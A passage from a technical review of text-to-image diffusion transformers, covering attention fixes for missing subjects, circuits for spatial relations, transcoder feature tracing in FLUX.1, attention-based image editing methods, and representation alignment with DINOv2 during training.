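The ninth block, where the bear and the panda first separate, is also the one *Seg4Diff* singled out for matching words to regions.

The proposed fix changes the latent during the first half of sampling to reduce three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{blocks}}+0.2\,L_{\text{encoders}}+0.001\,L_{\text{overlap}}$$

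The first makes the maps of the fifth to eighth blocks more like those of the ninth to twelfth, the second makes the CLIP and T5 maps agree, and the third penalises overlap between subjects. At step 5, the method checks how much of each subject's region also belongs to another subject. If the share exceeds 20 percent, it restarts from the same noise and keeps the most ambiguous subject out of the overlapping area. If the overlap returns, it can discard the image.

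Wei, Chen and colleagues tested this on 90 prompts and had GPT-4o mini judge whether all the subjects appeared:

| Method on SD3 | 2 subjects | 3 subjects | 4 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68.2% | 31.2% | 22.5% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 69.9% | 33.8% | 24.2% |
| CONFORM, an earlier method based on contrasting attention maps | 89.5% | 72.1% | 43.7% |
| Three losses and restart | 90.9% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
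| The same, discarding predicted failures | 90.9% | 83.9% | 68.7% |

The improvement was smaller when measured with an object detector. With four subjects and no images discarded, the score rose from 33.1 to 52.7 percent. Attend-and-Excite hardly helps, probably because neither "duck" nor "goose" lacks attention. Both words get it from the same part of the image.

With three subjects, the success rate measured by the detector rose by 8.3 points with the block loss, another 8.6 with the overlap loss, about 2.5 with the encoder loss and 9.4 with the restart. Disagreement between encoders therefore seems to matter least, and it cannot occur in FLUX.1, which takes all its text tokens from T5. Reversing the block loss, so that the later blocks were pushed to match the earlier ones, made the example pictures worse, which supports the claim that the later blocks are more reliable. It is weaker evidence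 that confused maps cause the missing animals, because changing the latent affects everything the network computes from it.

Forcing subjects apart can also have side effects. *FOCUS* (2025) tested a related method, Self-Cross Guidance, on SD3.5 and found that the method often produced cartoon-like textures and sometimes extra copies of an object.

### A head for places and a head for shapes

Even after a model separates two objects, it still has to determine which one goes on the left. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) studies how a relation word controls the layout, using small models trained from scratch on a simple task. The 10,000 images each show two shapes on a grey background, with captions such as "red square is above and to the left of blue circle". There are three shapes, two colours and eight spatial relations.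 The models use the design of PixArt, a DiT in which the prompt enters only through cross-attention.

Some of the models encoded the prompt with T5, while others gave each token a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the sentence. The random vector for "above" contains no information about the word's meaning or the words around it, so the image network has to learn both.

Word order was essential. Without the position code, a model drew the right shapes 86 percent of the time but matched colours to shapes in only 41.5 percent of images and got the whole relation right in 20.7 percent. These last two rates are close to what guessing would give. Without their order, the words "red, square, above, blue, circle" fit four pictures, since either shape can be red and either can be on top. Two of the four have the right colours and one is right in every respect, so a model that drew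 the right shapes 86 percent of the time and guessed the rest would score 43 and 21.5 percent. With the position code, accuracy on relations rose to 84 percent, slightly above the 81 percent with T5.

In the largest random-vector model, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, two heads do most of this work. Layers and heads count from 0:

1. Head 8 in layer 2 reads the relation. It is active from the first step, when the image is pure noise, so its queries can only depend on position. With $e_p$ for the position code of an image token and $e_r$ for the processed embedding of the relation word, the score is

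$$s(p,r)=(W_q e_p)^\top(W_k e_r).$$

For "above", the scores rise smoothly toward the top of the picture. The score map for "below and right" is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". The head's output marks the image tokens where the first object should go.

2. Head 3 in layer 4 reads the shape. Between steps 4 and 8 of 14, the tokens in each marked region attend to the matching shape word, such as "square", and the head writes that shape into them.

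Wang and colleagues tested the connection between the two heads by giving the second head artificial image tokens made only of position codes and the first head's output. The tokens marked by the first head's output attended to "square". Without that output, the attention showed no clear pattern.

They also cut the first head's attention to the relation words, which lowered accuracy on relations from 67 to 33 percent, and the second head's attention to the shape words, which lowered accuracy on shapes from 90 to 76 percent. Doing the same to other heads had little effect. These two heads are clearly important, but they can't be the only route, since 33 percent is still above the 12.5 percent expected from random placement among eight relations. Two smaller models developed similar relation heads. The smallest, with three layers, did not, and it got only about 5 percent of relations right.

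### What changes with T5

With T5, hiding the relation words from the image network hardly mattered. Hiding the second shape word, "circle" in the example, lowered accuracy on shapes, colours and relations by 50 percent. T5 had already put the rest of the sentence into that word's vector, which Wang and colleagues approximated as a sum:

$$V^*_{\text{circle}}\approx V_{\text{circle}}+V_{\text{blue}}+V_{\text{square}}+V_{\text{above}}$$

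In T5's output, the word's own shape explained 37.5 percent of the variation in this vector and the relation explained 12.1 percent. After the image model's input layer, the shares were 14.9 and 21.3 percent, so training had strengthened the relation. Subtracting the vector for "lower left" from the sum and adding three times the vector for "lower right" moved the objects to the new layout in the example pictures and kept their shapes and colours. This is good evidence that the network uses the information about the relation in this token, although the edit was stronger than a normal change of prompt.

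The T5 model turned out to be fragile. Adding "the" before the second shape was enough to break it:

| Text encoder | Relations correct, usual wording | Relations correct, with "the" added |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| T5 | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| CLIP | 75.9% | 78.2% |

Averaged over all relations, adding "the" moved the first object about 34 pixels to the left relative to the second, in pictures 128 pixels wide. Wang and colleagues explain that "the" shifts the shape word's vector in a direction the network treats as a relation. They see this as a weakness of taking relations and objects from one token. But the CLIP model also takes the relation mainly from the second shape word, and adding "the" did not make it less accurate, so the problem must lie partly in how T5 represents the altered sentence. The training captions also had no "the" before a shape. A model trained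 on ordinary captions, where "the" is common, may be much less fragile.

In a second experiment with T5, *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*, Li and Wang got a different result. In a similar model with 6 layers and 36 heads, they found two early heads that turn the relation words themselves into directional patterns on an 8 by 8 grid. Zeroing one of them, head 0 in layer 0, cut spatial accuracy from 0.84 to 0.35. Zeroing both cut it by 64 points, 8.6 more than the two separate losses combined, so zeroing the other head alone cuts it by only about 7 points.

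Li and Wang also found a later stage, spread across layer 2, that handles colour and shape. Disabling it alone had almost no effect, but disabling it together with layer 0 damaged colour and shape much more than expected from disabling each separately. They would have missed this stage if they had measured only spatial accuracy.

The two T5 results may be compatible. Zeroing a head removes the information it takes from every word, but masking a relation word leaves the copies of the relation that T5 has stored in other words. The network could therefore use the word "above" without depending on it.

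### From small models to MM-DiT

An MM-DiT could have a similar relation head. SD3 adds position vectors at the input, as these small models do, and RoPE could produce the same kind of gradient in FLUX.1. Because all text tokens in FLUX.1 are at position zero, a pair of column channels adds $\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos(\alpha-m\theta)$ to the score between a text token and an image token in column $m$. If $\alpha=0$ and the pair rotates by 80° across the picture, the cosine falls from 1 at the left edge to 0.17 at the right, which is the pattern a head would have to produce for the word "left". Neither study looked for such a head in FLUX.1 or SD3.

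There are also reasons for caution. The text tokens keep changing in an MM-DiT, so information about a relation could move from the "left" token to the "cube" token inside the image network, even if the encoder kept the two separate. It could also move into tokens that contain no words, as colour information did in Ge and colleagues' editing experiments. T5 may merge relations with objects less in ordinary prompts than in these short, repetitive captions. Kaplan and colleagues found information flowing between different items of a prompt in only 11 percent of cases, though they mostly studied objects, not relations.

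PixArt-Sigma, which also uses cross-attention, was the only large pretrained model tested, and it managed the task for just 8 of 30 pairs of objects. For one prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", Wang and colleagues masked each word in turn and found that the relation word mattered most and the nouns contributed less. PixArt-Sigma uses T5, and this result looks more like Li and Wang's than like the one from Wang and colleagues' own T5 model. The small models show what a diffusion transformer can learn, but finding out whether an MM-DiT learned the same thing requires looking inside one.

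### Tracing features through FLUX.1

*DifFRACT*, by Mazur and colleagues, does this for FLUX.1 [schnell]. It uses transcoders, which are wide networks that each imitate one MLP. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few features:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x'+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{MLP}(x)\approx W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x'$ is the input $x$, rescaled according to the timestep. Training penalises large values of $z$, so on average at most 1.2 percent of the 49,152 features are active for a token. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "red" or "left", judging by the words or image patches that activate them most. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for the text MLP and one for the image MLP in each of blocks 0 to 15.

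They then built graphs that trace a feature back to its sources:

1. Choose a prompt, a denoising step and a target feature, such as "red" in the image tokens at block 10.
2. Run FLUX.1 once and freeze its attention weights and normalisation factors. Replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the transcoder's error. The output stays the same for this prompt, but the target's input is now a simple sum of contributions.
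3. Calculate what each earlier feature contributes:

$$A_{i\to f}=z_i\,(g\odot\text{gate})^\top d_i$$

The feature has activation $z_i$ and writes along the vector $d_i$. The gate comes from AdaLN modulation, and $g$ measures how strongly the target responds to a change at that point in the residual stream.

4. Do the same for the most influential sources, up to 1,000 times. Then merge copies of a feature at different positions and drop the weakest connections.

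A graph takes about 40 minutes to compute on one H100 GPU, and the finished graphs for image features have a median of 310 nodes. Contributions can cross between text and image through joint attention.

The graphs are only partly faithful to the model. Swapping in all 32 transcoders at once preserved the composition but changed fine details, and the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. For text-token targets, features explained 84 percent of the target input that depends on the prompt and the image. For image-token targets, they explained only 46 percent, and errors accounted for another 30 percent. Mazur and colleagues also removed single features from the original FLUX.1 and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets.

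Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph can show what a word contributes to an image token but not why the token attends to that word. So it can't be used to test the explanation for missing animals in SD3, which is about what tokens attend to.

### Text features that place and colour objects

The text influences the image mostly in the early steps. In graphs for 20 image features, text sources supplied 89.9 percent of the total contribution at the first of four steps and 5.4 percent at the last. Multiplying the text features for "cat" by −30 in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 percent of images, but doing so in the last two steps never removed it. The text's share fell almost as far in FLUX.1 [dev], but was still 36 percent near the end in SD3.5-medium.

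For "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph of the image feature for red contains text features for "left" from around block 7. When the two objects are swapped in the prompt, the graph contains features for "right" instead. The "left" features are active on the whole phrase "red house on the left", so the text tokens already combine the object with its place. This resembles the small T5 model, although either T5 or the first blocks of FLUX.1 could have combined them.

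Multiplying the "right" features by 10 and the "left" features by −10 put the red object in the right half of the image 85 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for changing the "left" features alone. At three times that strength, the combined change ruined 59 of 80 images. Mazur and colleagues found no clear spatial features in the image tokens. Their graphs therefore leave out the step that turns a word into a location, which the relation head performs in the small models.

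Colours involve a competition between sources. For "a white stop sign", features on the words "stop sign" push the image towards red while those for "white" push against it, and red often wins. Mazur and colleagues tried to correct this on eight prompts with 30 seeds each by multiplying the image feature for red and three text features by −80:

| Features changed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
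|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and three features that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three features from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The graph seems more useful for keeping the object intact, but the gap in destroyed objects was only 2.5 points when a vision-language model judged the same images. The advantage was larger in FLUX.1 [dev]. Among images that had come out red before the change, the same vision-language model judged the object destroyed in 7.2 percent, compared with 31.3 percent.

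The evidence on swapped colours is weaker. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of the blue image feature includes a few text features for red, but they are 10 to 100 times weaker than the main sources. Across 16 such prompts, multiplying these features by 30 turned the blue object red in 25 percent of images and the surroundings red in 62.5 percent. The features can therefore give an object the wrong colour when they are strong enough. A better test would be to suppress them in images where FLUX.1 swaps the colours by itself.

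Text features can also suppress an object. For example, one that is active on "dog" suppresses the image features for cats. Reversing this feature and suppressing the dog features turned the dog into a cat in 36.1 percent of images. Suppressing the dog features alone, but more strongly, did so in 2.8 percent.

Negation doesn't seem to use such a mechanism. For prompts like "a room without a cat", a text feature for emptiness is active on the word "without". Strengthening it and related features left the cat out of only 12.5 percent of images, compared with 8.75 percent normally. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the animal from all 80 images. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text tokens represent the negation correctly but fail to pass it on. The features may instead represent empty rooms in general, with no connection to the cat.

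## Attention editing: which U-Net methods still work

Avrahami et al. and Wei et al. edit images by copying keys and values from a run with the original prompt into a run with the edited prompt. To edit a real photograph, such methods usually start with inversion, which works backwards from the photograph to noise that the model can turn back into it. Copying attention between runs comes from the U-Net era, and the two best-known U-Net methods copy different things.

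Prompt-to-Prompt (2022) copies the cross-attention maps. If "a cat on a chair" becomes "a dog on a chair", every image position gives "dog" the weight it gave "cat" in the first run, so the dog appears where the cat was. With $A$ for the attention map, the output is

$$o=A^{\text{src}}\,V^{\text{new}}.$$

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MasaCtrl*, work in the self-attention layers instead. The new picture keeps its own queries but uses the source picture's keys and values:

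$$o=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^{\text{new}}(K^{\text{src}})^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V^{\text{src}}$$

MasaCtrl preserves appearance by reusing image features from the source. For example, the leg of a running dog can take its fur from the leg of the sitting dog in the source, so the pose changes but the animal stays the same. Prompt-to-Prompt instead preserves layout by reusing the attention maps, which determine where information goes.

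When Cao and colleagues shared keys and values at every step and in every layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4, they got a near copy of the source image. To let the new layout form, they left the first 4 of 50 steps alone. After that, they shared keys and values only in the decoder, the half of the U-Net that enlarges the grid. They also used cross-attention maps as masks to stop an object from taking on the background's texture. The method can only reuse what the source shows. In one example, a raised hand came out malformed because the palm was not visible in the source.

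### What joint attention breaks

Prompt-to-Prompt relies on each image token's text weights adding up to 1, which they don't in joint attention. Suppose 30 percent of an image token's attention went to text in the source run and 10 percent does in the new one. Pasting in the old text weights makes the token's weights add up to 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. Copying the scores before the softmax avoids this, but it also changes the weights on the image tokens.

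The method also has to match the words of the two prompts. CLIP turns "panda" and "dragon" into one token each, but Shin and colleagues point out that T5 splits "panda" into three, so replacing it with "dragon" shifts every later token by two positions. Even if the words are matched perfectly, the text tokens change in every block, so an attention map from block 15 no longer corresponds to fixed word vectors.

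MasaCtrl's rule about layers has no direct counterpart either, because an MM-DiT has no decoder half. DiTCtrl, a method for long videos, still shares keys and values only in the later blocks. In *ConsistEdit*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute structural errors in DiTCtrl's edits to this choice. When they exchanged queries and keys in only the last half of SD3's blocks, they had much less control over structure than when they used all the blocks, and some pictures were corrupted. Their evidence is a set of example images, and it concerns queries and keys rather than the keys and values that MasaCtrl shares. But Avrahami and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, who shared keys and values in FLUX.1, also chose blocks spread throughout the network.

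### Replacing the image queries and keys

Shin and colleagues first tested which part of the attention matrix preserves a picture. They took attention maps from a run with the prompt "a photo-realistic bear dancing in the mountain" and put them into a run with an empty prompt. Replacing the I2I part alone reproduced most of the layout and geometry, while replacing T2T had the least effect. Replacing the whole matrix gave the closest match.

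Replacing the whole matrix is a poor way to edit, though. It combines the source's T2T weights with the new prompt's values, so a weight meant for one word is applied to another. With very different prompts, this caused unwanted changes in the picture. Shin and colleagues therefore leave the text alone and replace only the image tokens' queries and keys, in the first 20 percent of the steps. The scores become

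$$\begin{bmatrix}q_{\text{txt}}^{\text{new}}(k_{\text{txt}}^{\text{new}})^\top & q_{\text{txt}}^{\text{new}}(k_{\text{img}}^{\text{src}})^\top\\[2pt] q_{\text{img}}^{\text{src}}(k_{\text{txt}}^{\text{new}})^\top & q_{\text{img}}^{\text{src}}(k_{\text{img}}^{\text{src}})^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

and all the values come from the new run. The I2I scores are exactly the source's, T2T is untouched, and in I2T the source's image queries look for matches among the new prompt's keys. No word-by-word matching is necessary. Replacing only the I2I part gave nearly identical pictures, but it requires computing the full attention matrix explicitly, which rules out the fast attention routines and can triple the running time.

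Shin and colleagues compared this with two simple baselines on 60 pairs of prompts. LPIPS measures the difference from the source picture, and the CLIP score measures the match with the new prompt:

| Method | SD3, LPIPS | SD3, CLIP | FLUX.1 [dev], LPIPS | FLUX.1 [dev], CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, same noise | 0.594 | 0.377 | 0.579 | 0.359 |
| Source prompt for 20% of the steps, then the new one | 0.325 | 0.344 | 0.251 | 0.311 |
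| Source's image queries and keys for 20% of the steps | 0.380 | 0.359 | 0.369 | 0.339 |

The method falls between the baselines on both measures, which is a reasonable compromise. But the numbers alone don't show that it is better than switching prompts a little earlier.

The distilled model FLUX.1 [schnell] uses only four steps, and replacing the queries and keys in all 57 blocks during even one of them often reproduced the source image regardless of the new prompt. Shin and colleagues replace them only in the first 38 blocks. They believe that later blocks influence the result more, but they always replaced blocks starting from the first, so including later blocks also meant replacing more blocks. Their test therefore can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of number.

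### Noisy maps and an old benchmark

Shin and colleagues also use a word's I2T map as a mask to confine an edit to one object, as Prompt-to-Prompt does with cross-attention maps. These maps were smooth in SD3 but noisier in the larger SD3.5-Large and FLUX.1, and the noise left visible flaws in the edited pictures. We can't conclude that size is the cause, because the comparison covers only a handful of models and they also differ in design.

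The remedy is to choose blocks carefully and blur the maps. Using 100 prompts and masks from a segmentation model, Shin and colleagues ranked every block by how well its maps outlined the objects. After blurring, the best five in FLUX.1 [dev] were blocks 11, 12, 14, 17 and 18. Without blurring, blocks 10, 13 and 50 replaced 12, 14 and 17, so some noisy maps evidently contain a good outline. In SD3, the best five were the same with or without blurring. *Seg4Diff* also found blocks 12 and 17 to be the two strongest in FLUX.1.

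On real photographs, the newer architecture did not clearly win. PIE-Bench contains 700 edits, and PSNR here measures how well the background survives:

| Method | Model | Background, PSNR | Match with the new prompt, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 27.28 | 25.34 |
| MasaCtrl | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 22.66 | 24.70 |
| Inversion alone | FLUX.1 [dev] | 23.73 | 24.56 |
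| Shin and colleagues, narrow mask | FLUX.1 [dev] | 24.79 | 24.62 |
| Shin and colleagues, wide mask | FLUX.1 [dev] | 19.92 | 25.43 |

Prompt-to-Prompt on an old U-Net preserved the background best and came within 0.1 points of the best CLIP score. The test conditions were not equal, however, because the U-Net methods in the table used a more accurate inversion method and ran at 512 by 512 instead of 1024 by 1024. Shin and colleagues also note that FLUX.1 tends to sharpen the benchmark's slightly noisy photographs, which lowers its PSNR. The table is therefore weak evidence about which attention-editing method is better, but it does show that a model that generates better images does not necessarily edit them better.

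### The same replacement from a different starting point

*QK-Edit* derives almost the same method from experiments that disable parts of the network. Bypassing attention in single blocks of HunyuanVideo changed the video's spatial arrangement, while bypassing the MLP made hardly any difference.

The team then set parts of FLUX.1's attention matrix to zero. Zeroing T2I, where text tokens attend to image tokens, barely changed the image. When they zeroed I2T, where image tokens attend to text tokens, FLUX.1 failed to produce a proper image. Losing the prompt should only produce an unrelated image, as an empty prompt does. Either the image tokens need the text tokens for more than the prompt's content, or zeroing I2T puts the network into a state that never occurred in training.

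The safest conclusion from the T2I result is that FLUX.1 can draw an ordinary picture without T2I. This seems to conflict with the evidence that text tokens pass on information from the image in Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, but FLUX.1 has no template tokens, and here it had no reference picture. FLUX.1's text tokens do encode whether an object is missing, but an example with nothing missing cannot show whether the model uses that information.

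*QK-Edit* concludes that an edit should control I2I and I2T and can ignore side effects on T2I. Like Shin and colleagues, it replaces the image tokens' queries and keys. It does this for the first 30 percent of the steps in FLUX.1 [dev] and the first 20 percent in HunyuanVideo. On PIE-Bench, it narrowly beat RF-Solver, a method that reuses attention values, with a CLIP score of 0.264 against 0.257 and a DINO similarity of 0.776 against 0.769.

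*QK-Edit* made its clearest gain on generated videos, where it was compared with DiTCtrl on the same model. Consistency between frames rose from 0.904 to 0.951, and a score for how closely the change in the video matched the change in the prompt rose from 0.141 to 0.217. On real videos, *QK-Edit* led on three of four measures, but Flatten, an older method, scored higher on matching the prompt change (0.204 against 0.196).

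The team also compared different replacements within HunyuanVideo, on 43 long, high-resolution videos:

| Taken from the source | Consistency between frames | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values, added to the new ones | 0.896 | 19.87 |
| Values | 0.900 | 19.94 |
| Keys and values | 0.901 | 19.92 |
| Queries and keys | 0.908 | 20.08 |

These differences are small, and neither score measures how much of the source is preserved. In the example videos, replacing keys and values preserved the source better, but the results sometimes didn't match the new prompt. Replacing only the queries or only the keys produced videos that matched the prompt but often lost the source's structure.

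Yin and colleagues provide better evidence that queries and keys control structure while values control content. They edited colours and materials in 80 pictures with SD3 and measured how well the area outside the edit was preserved. PSNR was 24.3 when they reused the source's queries and keys, because the shapes stayed the same but the colours drifted. It rose to 38.0 when they reused the values instead, and to 38.9 when they reused all three. Their method therefore uses the source's queries and keys inside the edited area and all three outside it.

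This division also explains why Yin and colleagues can apply their method in every block, while Avrahami and colleagues got a near copy of the source image when they shared keys and values in all 57 blocks of FLUX.1. Using the source values in every block leaves little room for new content, which Yin and colleagues' method still allows because it keeps the new values.

### Changing a pose

Replacing queries and keys preserves the layout, so it is poorly suited to pose changes such as making a standing dog sit. Shin and colleagues tried various ways to reproduce MasaCtrl's pose changes in an MM-DiT, but none worked reliably.

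Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil is in Attention Sharing*, trace the difficulty in FLUX.1 [dev] to RoPE. They changed the prompt from "a woman is hugging a horse" to "a woman is fondling a horse", which moved the horse's head. With RoPE, a query on the horse's eye attended to the same position in the source image, where the woman's arm was, and the new image duplicated parts of the old one. Without RoPE, the query attended to the horse's eye on the other side of the source image, but the horse's fur also took on the yellow of the woman's hair. MasaCtrl did not have this problem in the same form because the U-Net's self-attention has no rotary encoding.

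Their method, SynPS, multiplies all positions by a factor $w$ between 0 and 1, much as LooseRoPE does, and adjusts it at every step. It compares the attention outputs of the two runs and averages a ratio over the blocks:

$$M=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\text{similarity of the image tokens}}{\text{similarity of the text tokens}}$$

If $M$ is above 1, the picture has changed less than the prompt, and the next step ignores position ($w=0$). If $M$ is below 0.9, the picture has drifted too far, and the next step uses the full encoding ($w=1$). In between, $w$ changes linearly, so $M=0.95$ gives $w=0.5$.

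SynPS shares keys and values in the 13 content-dependent blocks from Wei and colleagues' FreeFlux, which makes the effect of RoPE easy to isolate. On 200 edits of poses, expressions and viewpoints, the average ratings from two judges were:

| Sharing in FLUX.1 [dev] | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 6.78 |
| With full RoPE | 4.23 | 7.39 |
| Without RoPE | 4.79 | 7.82 |
| With adaptive RoPE (SynPS) | 5.43 | 7.87 |

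Both judges preferred sharing without RoPE to sharing with it, which supports the diagnosis. The benefit of adjusting $w$ is less certain, because GPT-4o's results for the last two rows are almost the same.

Models trained for editing can skip part of this procedure. As *AttnRouter* (2026) describes, Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX Kontext receive the source picture as extra tokens in the joint sequence. The new picture's queries can therefore use the source's keys and values in every block without a second run, and the model learns how much to use them during training.

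The table compares the main U-Net findings with the evidence from MM-DiTs:

| Finding in U-Nets | In MM-DiTs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention among image positions holds the layout | Carries over | I2I maps alone reproduced most of the bear picture's layout (Shin and colleagues) |
| The layout forms in the early steps | Carries over | Replacing queries and keys in the first 20 to 30 percent of the steps preserves it (Shin and colleagues, *QK-Edit*) |
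| A word's attention map outlines its object | Changed: use I2T from selected blocks, and blur it in large models | Block rankings against segmentation masks (Shin and colleagues) |
| Copying cross-attention maps keeps the layout | Changed: copy the image tokens' queries and keys, and leave the text alone | Copying the text part as well caused unwanted changes (Shin and colleagues, Yin and colleagues) |
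| Sharing keys and values keeps the appearance in a new pose | Changed: in FLUX.1, choose the blocks and weaken RoPE | Ratings rose from 4.23 to 5.43 with Gemini as judge (Chen and colleagues) |
| Control belongs in the decoder layers | Fails | Using only the last half of SD3's blocks weakened control, in example images (Yin and colleagues) |
| Text vectors stay fixed, so maps can be swapped word by word | Fails | Text tokens pick up information from the image (Baek and colleagues), and T5 splits words unevenly (Shin and colleagues) |

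## Visual features inside the image tokens

Attention editing can copy the contents of image tokens from one run to another without revealing what those contents are. *Seg4Diff* showed that the tokens form groups that match objects. The next section covers their use for matching points between two images. Other work examines what the tokens encode at each depth and noise level, and how much of that information the generator uses. Most of this evidence comes from small models that generate images of ImageNet classes. The usual test model is SiT, which has DiT's architecture but is trained as a rectified flow model.

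### Two measurements

Linear probing tests whether a block's activations reveal what a picture shows. Researchers freeze the generator, run labelled photographs through it, average the image tokens after a given block and train one linear layer to predict the label:

$$\bar h=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}h_n,\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_c\,(W\bar h+b)_c$$

Only $W$ and $b$ change during this training, so high accuracy means that the information was already there in a simple form.

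CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment) needs no labels. It measures whether two networks agree on which images are alike. Let $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ be the vectors that the two networks produce for image $i$:

$$A(\phi,\psi)=\sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_{ij}\,\big(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j-m_i\big)\big(\psi_i\cdot\psi_j-m'_i\big),\qquad \text{CKNNA}=\frac{A(\phi,\psi)}{\sqrt{A(\phi,\phi)\,A(\psi,\psi)}}$$

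Here $m_i$ and $m'_i$ are image $i$'s average dot products with all the images, one for each network. The factor $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$ in both networks, and 0 otherwise. For example, a basset hound and a beagle count as a pair only if both networks place them close together.

A high score is weaker evidence that the networks place images at the same distances from each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), a study of similarity between networks in general, found that agreement drops substantially when the distances must match too. Both measurements also reduce each image to one vector, so they cannot show what individual tokens encode.

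### A peak around block 20

*Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) applied both measurements to the largest SiT, a 28-block model trained for 7 million steps. Probe accuracy rose with depth to a peak at layer 20, still well below DINOv2's, and then fell quickly. Yu and colleagues suggest that the last blocks must discard some of this information to produce fine detail. However, later blocks may store the class in another form, so the fall shows only that the class becomes harder for a linear layer to read.

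The CKNNA measurements used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and $k=10$. SiT's features agreed with DINOv2's more than those of MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden patches, but less than those of MoCo v3, an encoder that learns by comparing views of the same picture. Agreement grew slowly with model size and training time, and a large gap remained after 7 million steps. The original DiT showed the same pattern.

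### Adding DINOv2 to the training

Yu and colleagues suspected that learning good features was the slow part of training, so they supplied the features directly. Their method, REPA, also produced the REPA models whose conditioning vectors Pham and colleagues studied. DINOv2 receives the clean image and returns a vector $y_n$ for each patch. SiT receives the noisy latent, and a small MLP $p$ converts its token $h_n$ at a chosen block to DINOv2's format. The extra loss rewards similarity between the two:

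$$L=L_{\text{velocity}}-\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(y_n,\;p(h_n)\big)$$

Yu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and applied the loss at block 8. After training, they discarded DINOv2 and the MLP. The largest SiT reached an FID of 8.3 after 7 million steps without REPA and 7.9 after 400,000 steps with it, about 17.5 times faster. REPA also lowered FID from 6.05 to 4.73 in a small MM-DiT trained on captioned photographs.

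The best block for the loss was not the one where the class was easiest to read. Yu and colleagues varied the block in a 24-block SiT and measured probe accuracy at the same place:

| Block with the loss | Probe accuracy there | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8 |
| 6 | 66.2% | 10.3 |
| 8 | 68.1% | 10.0 |
| 12 | 69.4% | 11.2 |
| 16 | 71.1% | 12.1 |

From block 8 on, accuracy rose while the images got worse. Part of the rise may reflect depth, because later blocks have had more computation. But the table shows that more readable features do not guarantee better images. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that early alignment leaves more blocks free for detail.

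### Why the speed-up is indirect evidence

REPA's speed-up doesn't establish that SiT trained slowly because it lacked the visual features DINOv2 had learned. The speed-up is measured in training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run DINOv2 and the 142 million images DINOv2 was trained on. Those extra images are not the whole explanation, since encoders trained only on ImageNet also lowered FID, from 18.8 to about 12. But REPA also gives the first eight blocks a training signal that doesn't pass back through the rest of the network. Many different targets could help in that way, whether or not they supply features that SiT lacked.

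The benefit also changes during training. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, a survey by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), describes a follow-up called HASTE, which compared the directions in which the two losses push the weights. The losses reinforced each other for about the first 200,000 steps and pushed in nearly unrelated directions for the next 200,000. After that, alignment could erase details that the generator was learning, so HASTE switches it off partway through training. Another follow-up, SARA, found that REPA does not reproduce the overall structure of DINOv2's features. The 50 strongest directions held 82.6 percent of the variation (measured by squared singular values or a similar energy measure) in REPA's features, against 63.9 percent in DINOv2's.

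### Spatial structure or global meaning

Yu and colleagues had found that encoders with higher probe accuracy generally produced better images when used as targets. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Representation Alignment*, tested this on 27 encoders. They compared each encoder's probe accuracy with several measures of spatial structure, the simplest of which is

$$\text{LDS}=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{near pairs}}\cos(x_i,x_j)-\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{distant pairs}}\cos(x_i,x_j),$$

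where $x_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$. The score is high if neighbouring patches are much more alike than distant ones. Across the 27 encoders, the correlation with FID had a strength of only 0.26 for probe accuracy, but 0.85 to 0.89 for the spatial measures. A few examples show how large the mismatch can be:

| Target for the largest SiT | Encoder's probe accuracy | FID after 100,000 steps |
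|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-G | 82.8% | 32.3 |
| WebSSL-1B | 76.0% | 26.1 |
| PE-Spatial-B | 53.1% | about 21 |
| DINOv2 | 70.7% | 19.2 |
| DINOv2, with its summary vector added to every patch | 78.5% | 25.4 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same encoder. Adding half of DINOv2's summary vector to every patch made the class easier to read but the images worse. Adding a shared vector makes all patches more alike. For example, if two patch vectors of length 1 are at right angles, adding a third vector of length 1 at right angles to both raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5. The test shows that losing contrast between patches can hurt more than gaining global information helps. It doesn't show that global information is useless, since the two changed together.

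Better evidence on that point comes from SIFT and HOG, hand-designed descriptors of edges and local shapes that contain no learned knowledge of objects. Singh and colleagues found that using them as targets still improved training, though less than using the best encoders did.

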